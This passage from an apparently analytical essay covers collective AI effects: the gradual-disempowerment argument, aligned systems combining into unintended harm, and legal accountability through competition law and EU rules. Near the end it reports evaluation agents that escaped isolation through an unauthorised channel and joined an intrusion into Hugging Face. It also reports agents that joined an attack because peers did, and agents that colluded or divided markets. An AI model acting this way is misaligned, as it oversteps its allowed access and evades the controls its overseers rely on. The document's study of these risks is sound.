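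Naito and Shirado suggest that the supposed prediction led some people to treat their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. Some philosophers defend this way of reasoning, and Naito and Shirado do not call it irrational. But the participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy don't fully explain their choices. If the AI is right with probability p, a person who reasons this way expects 3p dollars from taking Box B alone and 4 − 3p from taking both, so Box B alone is better only if p is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 or 63 per cent on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both.

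Other motives may have contributed. People who were more willing to take risks chose Box B alone more often. So did people who knew more about AI, which counts against the idea that the effect comes from ignorance about it.

Predictions from human experts also influenced people's choices. In a third study, 303 people read about situations such as a job interview. They chose the equivalent of Box B alone in 10.6 per cent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 36.6 per cent with a human expert's prediction.

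In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. The supposed AI always predicted one box in half of the conditions and two in the other half. When it always predicted two, fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on, though 30.6 per cent still did so in the last round. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people changed their behaviour.

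Someone who keeps finding Box B empty has a good reason to start taking both boxes. This explains the rising accuracy more simply than Naito and Shirado's comparison to a self-fulfilling prophecy. An observer who saw only the accuracy rise might still conclude that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

The studies are good evidence that belief in a prediction can change a choice without persuasion or any restriction on what people may do. The data don't fully support the title, because the researchers recorded choices, estimates of accuracy and written explanations, but not which futures people considered. The studies also involved only one supposed AI at a time, and the researchers deliberately misled participants about it. But the researchers said nothing about its accuracy, so participants' confidence in it came from their own assumptions. People might make similar assumptions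 about a real system that nobody designed to impress them.

### Fluent answers and the practice of justification

A search engine gives people a list of documents to compare, while a chatbot gives them a single answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that getting a single answer makes it optional for users to evaluate what they read. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so people feel they know something without having judged it.

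Their argument combines a claim about models with a claim about people. They say that language models only continue patterns in text and do not form beliefs about the world. If this means that the models' answers cannot rest on sound reasoning, it is hard to reconcile with AI systems that produce new, computer-checked proofs. But the claim about people doesn't depend on the claim about models, because even a model with an excellent justification for every answer could leave its users unable to justify those answers themselves.

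Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often people stop checking. People could also skip checking before chatbots existed, for instance by reading only the first search result. The change matters most where several systems give the same fluent answer, as in the town, because disagreement is one of the main things that prompt people to ask for reasons.

### How AI advice could widen people's choices

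AI can also give people access to arguments they would never have found alone. Someone without a lawyer can ask a chatbot what a contract means, why a court might disagree and which documents to read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could broaden access to specialised knowledge and improve collective decisions. The researchers work for Google and Google DeepMind, which develop such systems, but they also warn that badly designed agents could weaken people's skills.

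Several studies support parts of this case. Wright and colleagues found that the claims they collected from chatbots were mostly becoming more diverse. Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate program improved people's own estimates, and Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel found that an AI that asked questions improved people's own ideas. So AI assistance need not replace a person's reasoning.

None of these studies measured whether people with AI advice consult more independent sources or become better at defending and correcting their beliefs. Each person can also see more arguments while the population as a whole sees less variety, as in the diversity paradox. Someone who used to read one local newspaper benefits when a chatbot summarises twenty. But if everyone in the country reads the same summary, an error in it will reach people whose different newspapers might once have exposed it.

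Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems that record where information comes from. The town's residents could learn from such records that their ten advisers run on one model. The residents would still need an independent source to consult, and someone would have to maintain one even though the shared model was usually right.

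## The argument that unintended effects could end human influence

People could lose their influence over society through the combined effects of many useful AI systems that each do their job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this worry. It defines disempowerment as people no longer being able to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and argues that this could become permanent and could even lead to human extinction.

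### The argument in five premises

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, pay taxes, keep order and pass on ideas.
2. AI reduces that need by doing more of the work, including the thinking.
3. Competition favours companies and states that replace people with AI over those that don't.
4. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so people who lose influence over one also lose some of their influence over the others.
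5. As people's influence shrinks, so does their ability to reverse the change.

If each premise holds strongly enough, people could lose control of their future without any AI system seeking power. A company automates its accounts to lower costs, and a person asks a chatbot for the news to save time.

People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people matters more. Someone can buy coffee because thousands of people along the supply chain want wages, and because other people will pay for the buyer's own work. When they wrote, pay for work came to about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. They argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has existed without it.

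People could lose influence while getting richer. In a hypothetical economy, people direct 90 per cent of spending and AI systems direct the rest. If total spending grows by 10 per cent a year and people's spending grows by 2 per cent, then after 30 years people spend 81 per cent more but direct only 9 per cent of the total.

### Where the argument came from

Writers on AI risk had often divided harms into misuse by people and accidents caused by faulty systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the situation in which people act. One of their examples is the European railways of 1914. On a prominent but disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring about a world war even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and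 Dafoe argue that in such situations, changing one person's or company's behaviour often does little to reduce the danger.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly and easily. A campaign can test messages on Bob until one persuades him to vote for Alice, but it can't discover in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals, until strategies optimised for profit or reported satisfaction shape society more than human reasoning does. He presented this as a danger if researchers fail to align AI with people's intentions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

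In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) explained why such a process might be hard to stop. A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant keeps going if one member wanders off, and the straggler soon catches up. In Critch's story, automated companies trade increasingly with one another until they no longer need people, who realise too late what has happened. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and then with banks that automate instead of falling behind. Each version ends the same way because competition to produce more pushes in the same direction.

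One test for intent is to block the usual route to a joint effect and see whether the effect comes about another way. Strong competition complicates this test because it may open another route even though nothing in the market represents the result as a goal.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Some of the best evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. According to research cited by Kulveit and colleagues, these states depend less on their citizens and can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. By contrast, states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to expand schooling and political rights.

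This tendency has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also support retired people whose work nobody needs, because retired people vote and younger people care about them. Institutions can therefore serve people for reasons other than needing them, but nobody has seen whether those reasons would last in a state that needed almost no one.

The claim that AI will remove most of the need for people is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in nearly all kinds of thinking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect rapid progress, but they see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI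 research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Better models may close that gap, but institutions might still need people to give consent or take responsibility.

### Culture and public opinion

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to mean beliefs, values, practices, art and media, and treat these as competing to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, the damage from harmful ideas has been limited because they needed people to believe and repeat them, and because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too.

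AI could weaken that limit, because AI systems can write, select and repeat ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, and later models learned from this text. Even Llama 3.1, another company's model, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

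Sydney is evidence that a cultural pattern can persist through AI training data, though people did much of the spreading. The pattern did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour. People were therefore still able to suppress a pattern they disliked, but one they liked or failed to notice might be harder to remove.

Persuasion may be a greater danger to people's choices. A campaign that tests one message a week gets about 208 results in the four years between elections, while a voter judging whether her last vote led to a better society gets one unclear result. Methods of winning votes can therefore improve much faster than voters' ability to judge where those methods are leading them. Campaigns that only want to win could make the public less thoughtful without intending to.

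People learn to recognise spam, propaganda and addictive design, and Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance cultural "antibodies". But learning takes time. Suppose people need five years to learn to resist a new kind of manipulation. If a new kind appears every ten years, they face an unfamiliar one half the time, but if one appears every year, they face five at once. AI could also speed up the learning, for instance by pointing out manipulation as people read. Nobody has measured whether people's learning or the arrival of new kinds of manipulation is speeding up more.

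AI may also change the standards by which people judge it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, suggests that widespread contact with AI could gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own. A survey might then find people satisfied with how much AI decides, partly because AI has changed their standards.

Every culture shapes what its members want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so a change in what people want would not prove that they had lost influence. A better test is whether people could still change course if they came to want something else. People might fail this test even while human art flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

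Experiments support only the first steps of this argument, and the claim that culture could come to depend mainly on machines is still a forecast. X's algorithm shifted some political attitudes, and a chatbot changed people's choice of words, which most of them didn't notice. But those studies lasted weeks or minutes, and none measured whether people had become less able to steer public debate. People may also push back, as speakers perhaps did when they dropped "delve". Knowledge collapse, if it occurred, would make such resistance harder by leaving people with less knowledge to judge by.

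### Competition and the pace of change

There is evidence that competition can weaken safeguards. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed someone it had detected early enough to stop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched off its emergency brake, partly because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. But this one case does not show that competition will remove people from most positions of influence.

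Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on AI's capabilities. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by two of the same authors, likewise compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

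Kapoor and colleagues criticise public resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. This resistance is also evidence against the strongest version of the competition premise, because it has kept people doing a job that a machine can do better.

Slow adoption is a better objection to a sudden takeover than to a gradual process. Taking sixty years to lose their influence instead of ten would help people only if they used the extra time well. Kapoor and colleagues want to use that time to reform institutions and help society withstand shocks. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that limits on AI would hold for long, because the more value companies and states give up by respecting a limit, the more reason they have to evade it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can repair institutions faster than competition weakens them.

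### Whether losses spread or provoke resistance

Institutions can make one another worse, but they can also correct one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, but governments later restricted smoking and the public turned against it.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that a correction in one area may only move the problem to another. For example, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer need their taxes.

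Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider checks and balances before arguing that these could fail. But their conclusion depends on the strength of both the harmful feedback and the feedback that counters it, and they do not estimate either.

An invented calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy. Each point lost there costs them a points of influence over the state, and each point lost over the state costs them b more points over the economy. Their total economic loss is

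10 + 10ab + 10(ab)² + … = 10/(1 − ab),

as long as ab is between −1 and 1. If a and b are both 0.5, the total is 13.3 points, so the damage spreads but soon stops. If both are 0.9, it is 52.6 points. If both are 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left.

However, people who lose economic influence may organise and gain political influence. If they gain half a point of influence over the state for every point they lose in the economy, a is −0.5. With b at 0.5, the economic loss shrinks from 10 points to 8. The argument succeeds only if the harmful feedback is strong and the resistance is weak, and nobody has measured either.

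Jedlička expects considerable resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rural rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also argues that fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before the technology arrives, and that America, Europe and China will follow different paths because their institutions differ, which counts against a single worldwide loss of human influence.

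The history is stronger evidence that people resist than that their resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and mechanisation continued after it. He also accepts that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that failed unrest might strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a state prevent protests, and that automating security forces would leave fewer people in them who could refuse an order.

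People might also disagree about whether there was anything to resist. Christiano expects people really would be getting richer for a while, and countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it. He put "people" in quotation marks, apparently to include AI systems.

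There is good evidence for a milder version of this claim, that early choices are often hard to undo. Jedlička cites railway gauges, which political decisions and events settled in the nineteenth century. The claim that correction would become impossible is a forecast that depends on the earlier forecasts, because it assumes that AI systems will already hold most of the power.

### Whether AI could help people keep their influence

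If AI systems did what their users wanted, users could ask them to watch for any loss of human influence and help resist it. A chatbot could explain a long bill to a citizen, compare a company's promises with its record or help neighbours organise a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with automated competitors.

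A related objection is that company owners would not obviously lose influence, because a fully automated company could compete as well as any other and still use its profits as its shareholders wished. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Ownership would also do little to protect the influence of the many people who own few shares or none.

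Loyal advisers are also of limited help when a problem comes from competition between their users. Suppose a manager asks an honest AI adviser whether to replace the company's purchasing staff with AI. The adviser may explain that people will lose influence over the economy if every company does this. But if rivals will do it anyway, the company would lose business by holding back and change almost nothing, so an adviser that served only the company would still recommend the replacement.

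To do better, advisers would have to help many companies reach an agreement. AI could make this easier by drafting terms and checking whether companies keep to them, though someone would still need the authority to enforce them. The objection therefore shows that disempowerment is avoidable if people can act together on better information.

### Whether aligning each system separately is enough

Großmann also defends the narrower claim that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that each do what people intend can together produce results that people do not intend. The claim can be tested only if the intention is clear beforehand, because otherwise any bad result could count as evidence of misalignment.

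Braess's commute, where trips take 80 minutes instead of 65, proves the claim for systems aligned with their own users. If each app instead weighed the delay its driver causes others as heavily as the driver's own time, 500 drivers would use the shortcut on the same roads, and the average trip would take 64.7 minutes.

Aligning each system can therefore be enough if every system serves everyone's interests. But the 500 drivers on the shortcut would take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 would take 67.5. Any of the 3,500 could save more than 20 minutes by switching to an app that served only its own customer, so competition would undo the better arrangement unless a rule bound all the apps.

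Großmann cites several experiments with groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues built organisations from models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. These organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity could lead a population of agents to adopt the opposite of their default position. Nakamura and colleagues found that giving agents a shared objective and letting them communicate privately could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, even without instructions to collude.

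As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. They are evidence that safety training may not carry over from single models to groups, but not that perfectly aligned models would fail. The same caution applies to a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. According to the evaluator METR, agents recognised that the attack was unintended but took part anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". The group seems to have weakened that agent's restraint, but a better-aligned agent might have refused.

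The claim that aligned AI systems can jointly cause unintended harm is well supported, but it does not establish that such harm could end human influence. For example, aligned navigation apps can together lengthen everyone's commute, but the city can still close the shortcut they send drivers through. Großmann agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that alignment is useful but that society also needs other defences.

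AI makes it easy to send hundreds of comments to a public consultation. Each request for help may be harmless, but together the resulting comments can overwhelm an office that was set up to handle only as many as people could write themselves. An AI company could stop this only by refusing requests that are each acceptable on their own. The office could instead change its own rules, as the computer science conference STOC did when it limited each author to five papers.

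## Who answers for an effect that nobody intended

An office that receives too many AI-written comments can change its own rules, but a person harmed by many AI systems together usually needs someone else to stop what they are doing or pay compensation. The law most often requires this only when a particular person or company was at fault and that fault caused the harm.

Suppose Clara has ten apps from ten companies. Each app sends her one message a night, when its AI predicts she is most likely to respond. Clara copes with up to four interruptions a night, but five or more leave her exhausted, so at least six companies would have to stop before she slept properly. One message is lawful and would do her no harm. If any one company stopped, nine messages would still arrive, so each company can truthfully say that she would be just as tired without its app.

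This is called the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it that name in 1980, when he described the difficulty of blaming any one official for what a government does. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing. The problem may also arise within each of Clara's apps, since one company can train a model, another can adapt it and a third can put it into an app. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites research suggesting that companies may sometimes create this problem on purpose.

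### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that a common definition counts someone as responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome, which often leaves no one responsible for a group decision. Lawyers also use a wider test, under which a contribution counts if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Any five messages are enough to exhaust Clara, and every message is a necessary part of some set of five. By this test, all ten companies helped cause her exhaustion.

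Moral responsibility, or who deserves blame, depends on what people knew and could have done. A company that knows nothing about the other nine apps deserves little blame. A company whose own research shows that its users receive ten messages a night deserves more, even if all it could do alone was warn them or propose a common limit. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a related problem, the "responsibility gap" that Andreas Matthias identified in 2004, in which a machine behaves in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses "responsibility voids" for cases where a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended.

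The law can assign responsibility without blame. For example, an employer may have to pay for an accident that a well-trained employee caused. People can also blame the wrong person. *The Conscience Fallacy* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for cases where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

### Why claims based on fault may fail

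Harm from interacting agents can fall outside several kinds of legal liability, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). If a failure spreads through a network of well-behaved agents, no agent's act has the close link to the harm, called proximate cause, that a negligence claim requires. If agents learn to collude, perhaps nobody had the guilty mind that many offences require. If every component works as specified, there is no defect to support a product liability claim.

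Some harms also show up only in statistics. Suppose that message-sending apps raise the number of exhausted people in a city from 100 to 110 in every thousand. The chance that the apps caused any one person's exhaustion is then 10 in 110, or about 9 per cent. Civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures every individual claim would fail, even though the apps had harmed ten people in every thousand.

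Courts have sometimes dealt with harm caused by many small contributions, however. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt*, an English case of 1873 about a blocked right of way, a judge reasoned that one wheelbarrow left in a passage might inconvenience nobody but a hundred would, and that no owner could then escape liability by pointing out that his own barrow did no damage. But the barrows were visible, and the person they obstructed already had a legal right to use the passage. Nobody has a comparable right to varied ideas or independent second opinions.

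### Pricing software and the need for an agreement

Competition law usually requires some form of agreement. The CMA explains that Britain's main prohibition applies to "an agreement or concerted practice", and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union uses almost the same words. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement, but rivals must still knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company answers for its pricing algorithm much as it does for an employee.

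Under EU competition law, a company can be liable for collusion even if it takes part only passively. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told agencies that it was capping their online discounts at 3 per cent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that if agencies knew of the message, courts could presume they had taken part in the collusion unless they had distanced themselves from it. But EU law lets a company adapt independently to what it expects its rivals to do, and two sellers have received no such message if their separate agents learn from public prices to avoid undercutting each other.

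In the United States, the Sherman Act likewise requires a "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy". American courts are examining whether to treat pricing tools as automatically illegal, like ordinary price-fixing, or to judge their effects case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *State antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* (2025). Prominent cases have concerned tools that rivals share. The Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of using landlords' confidential data. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reported that California consumers filed a proposed class action in June 2026, alleging that petrol retailers including Walmart and BP had used an AI tool to inflate prices.

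Several states have passed new laws, three of which Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* summarises.

| State | What the law restricts | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California | Using a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Using software that processes competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies | 1 January 2026 |
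| New Jersey | Coordinating rents, including through algorithms that use competitors' sensitive data | 1 July 2027 |

California lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reported that businesses that use their own pricing software are unaffected, citing a legislative staff analysis.

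New Jersey's law comes closest to covering coordination without an agreement in the ordinary sense. The June 2026 text of the New Jersey Legislature's *Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act* (2026) covers a "tacit agreement", defined as "mutual consent demonstrated without verbal or written communication". It also bans software that sets rents using several landlords' confidential data, even if nobody agreed to anything. But if landlords just use similar algorithms, the ban applies only if the software facilitates an express or tacit agreement. Landlords whose separate agents learned from public listings to keep rents high would probably escape the ban, because none of them had consented to a common policy.

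Some critics want liability to keep requiring an agreement. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told American regulators that liability should require evidence of coordination, not just parallel use of the same software. Similar prices can also result from similar costs. If a court condemned high prices without an agreement, it would have to tell each seller what to charge instead. Terziev and Gulker add in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (2026) that vague laws that differ between states leave companies unsure what is legal.

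In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and remedy coordination without establishing that the businesses reached any understanding or that anyone was at fault, because the purpose is to repair the market. However, this power covers only competition between businesses, so it would not help if chatbots had narrowed the range of people's beliefs.

### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

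Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company can breach the ban without intending the harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that in June 2026 the EU approved a delay to the separate duties for high-risk systems, which now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

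Investigators have to apply Article 5 to one system at a time. According to the Act's preamble, it may not be possible to assume that a company intended to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors it could not control, such as those it could not reasonably foresee. Other companies' systems may be such factors. The ten advisers that all ran on one model would not break the ban, because none of them used a manipulative technique.

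Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the whole EU AI Act for treating AI as a set of separate models and systems. They argue that when agents from different companies interact, regulators need "ecosystem-level information that no single actor can obtain on its own". Many companies that supply tools to AI agents fall outside the Act's main categories. People can't sue under the Act itself, so enforcement depends almost entirely on public authorities. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom work on enforcement.

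The duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply whether or not a company is at fault. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning" of their services at least once a year. These include risks to elections, public health and mental well-being. The companies must then reduce the risks and pay for independent audits. The duties have applied to the largest platforms since 2023.

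Here too, each company assesses its own service, so separate tests can miss much of what the systems do together, as in the constructed example of two video apps. Other parts of the Act could help fill this gap. Regulators publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks across platforms, and approved researchers can request internal data to study those risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

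### AI as a risky agent without intentions

A company might escape rules that depend on intent by giving a job to software that has no intentions. To prevent this, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether those who designed, maintained or deployed the program took reasonable care. People and companies would always be responsible for the program.

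The law already holds people responsible for some harms they didn't intend. A careless driver, for example, is liable for hitting someone by accident. In American tort law, someone who acts while substantially certain that harm will follow counts as having intended it, which is close to treating oblique intent as direct intent.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law considers a person's state of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because the fear of lawsuits would otherwise silence honest critics. A program has no such fear and no political liberty to protect, but the company behind it does fear lawsuits and may withhold useful answers to avoid them. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' interests but do not think these interests justify a more lenient standard for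 AI.

Others dispute the premise that AI lacks intentions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) offers factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. Chiappetta and Mahari would increase human oversight as a system's behaviour becomes more like intentional action, because they fear that responsibility will otherwise dissipate among developers, deployers and users. Standards of reasonable care would still work if some AI systems had intentions, because those standards don't depend on anyone's state of mind.

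It may be harder to find a person to answer for an effect that nobody intended when AI agents cause it. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to rivers, have always had human officeholders whom the law could question and replace. Because an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human behind it, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends ways to hold either the AI itself or an associated entity accountable.

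The proposal also leaves much of the problem of joint effects unsolved. Ayres and Balkin apply it to defamation and copyright, where one program's output can do the harm. But all ten of Clara's companies may have taken reasonable care. Similarly, even if a court presumed that two pricing agents had intended high prices, it would not have shown that anyone agreed to them. *Law-Following AI* (2025) discusses agents designed to obey the law, but a joint effect can arise even when every agent obeys it.

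### How to detect a joint effect

Someone has to notice an effect before anyone can answer for it. Investigators can start by measuring outcomes across all the systems in a market, such as petrol stations' margins or the share of job applicants whom every employer rejects. The CMA already screens markets for algorithmic collusion. But investigators can't tell from an unusual figure alone what caused it, and the researchers who studied German petrol stations had to infer which ones used pricing software. A register of which systems each company adopted, and when, would make it much easier to find the cause.

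To isolate a joint effect, investigators need places where some of the systems are missing. For two video apps, they could randomly assign towns to have both apps, only the first, only the second, or neither. If Y is the average viewing time, the part that exists only because both apps are running is

Y(both) − Y(first only) − Y(second only) + Y(neither).

In the constructed example, this is 25 − 14.3 − 14.3 + 10, or about 6.4 minutes a day. Estimating it as precisely as the effect of a single app takes about four times as many towns, because it combines the random errors of four smaller groups instead of two larger ones. Ten systems would have 1,024 possible combinations, so investigators could test only some of them.

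Few companies would withhold a product permanently, but many release products one region at a time. If a regulator chose the order at random, the regions still waiting would serve as a comparison group. Measuring an effect that takes years to build up would require some regions to wait for years, and their residents would miss the product's benefits. People also talk and trade across regional borders, which can make the comparison less reliable.

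Companies could test for some effects before release. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) propose that firms disclose the instructions they give to pricing agents and simulate how different wordings affect competition. In their small experiment, two agents that were told to be efficient divided a market between themselves after two rounds. But a company testing alone doesn't have its rivals' agents, so a regulator might have to bring the agents together for testing.

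Pooling records would reveal more, and Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting with information that companies already report under the AI Act. Rivals who share data directly may find it easier to coordinate prices. A regulator could avoid much of this risk by holding the records itself and publishing only totals. The Justice Department announced that American regulators have asked the public whether companies need clearer guidance on algorithmic pricing and data sharing. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about joint work on AI safety before deciding if it was a problem.

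### Remedies and who could impose them

If many decision-makers share a model's mistakes, using a wider variety of models might catch some of them. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends that AI agents reviewing scientific work come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each would record its judgement before seeing the others'. A large buyer, such as a health service, could impose similar rules on its suppliers. Some decisions would then go to less accurate models, and the gain might be small because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

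Randomization helps when the problem is that everyone makes the same choice. In the two-road experiment, GPT agents that had read a warning averaged 95 minutes. Fifty agents that each tossed a coin to pick a road would average about 61, close to the best possible 60. Once all of them were doing this, no agent could expect to gain by giving up the coin toss. App makers could introduce randomization without a regulator. It would have a greater drawback in hiring or medicine, where choosing at random sometimes means rejecting the better candidate or treatment.

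The RealPage settlement, which a court approved in May 2026, sets a precedent for slower retraining, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases, the Justice Department explains. This limits what landlords can learn about one another's current rents and slows any loop in which recommended rents become training data. However, the software may react late when the market changes, and delay alone may not prevent the harm. In Cao and Hu's model, the threshold for lasting high prices depends on how closely the recommendations match and on what sellers earn, not on how often the provider retrains.

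A charge can correct a harm without anyone proving fault. If the city in Braess's example set a toll on the shortcut worth 22.5 minutes of each driver's time, only 500 drivers would use it, the number that makes the average trip shortest. The toll would cancel the time they saved, so no app would have a reason to switch routes. Counting the toll, though, every driver would be slightly worse off than with the shortcut closed, unless the city returned the money. The city would need to know the travel times to set the toll, and nobody can yet calculate a comparable charge for making people's ideas more alike.

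The operator of a market or platform can change the rules under which agents interact. Lee and colleagues suggest limits on how much of a scarce resource each agent can take, audits of whole groups, and delays before agents see what the others have done. A delay can stop agents from following early movers, but it also withholds information that may be useful.

Agents may get around such rules. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security evaluations were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Operators therefore have to check that agents follow the rules, and Törnberg proposes keeping an identifiable person or organisation accountable for each agent.

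In Clara's case, the phone's maker could help by adding a setting that limits her apps to four messages a night in total. Unlike the ten companies, the maker can see all the messages arrive, though it is not to blame for them. The setting would also let the maker decide which four got through, and it might favour its own apps unless Clara could choose for herself.
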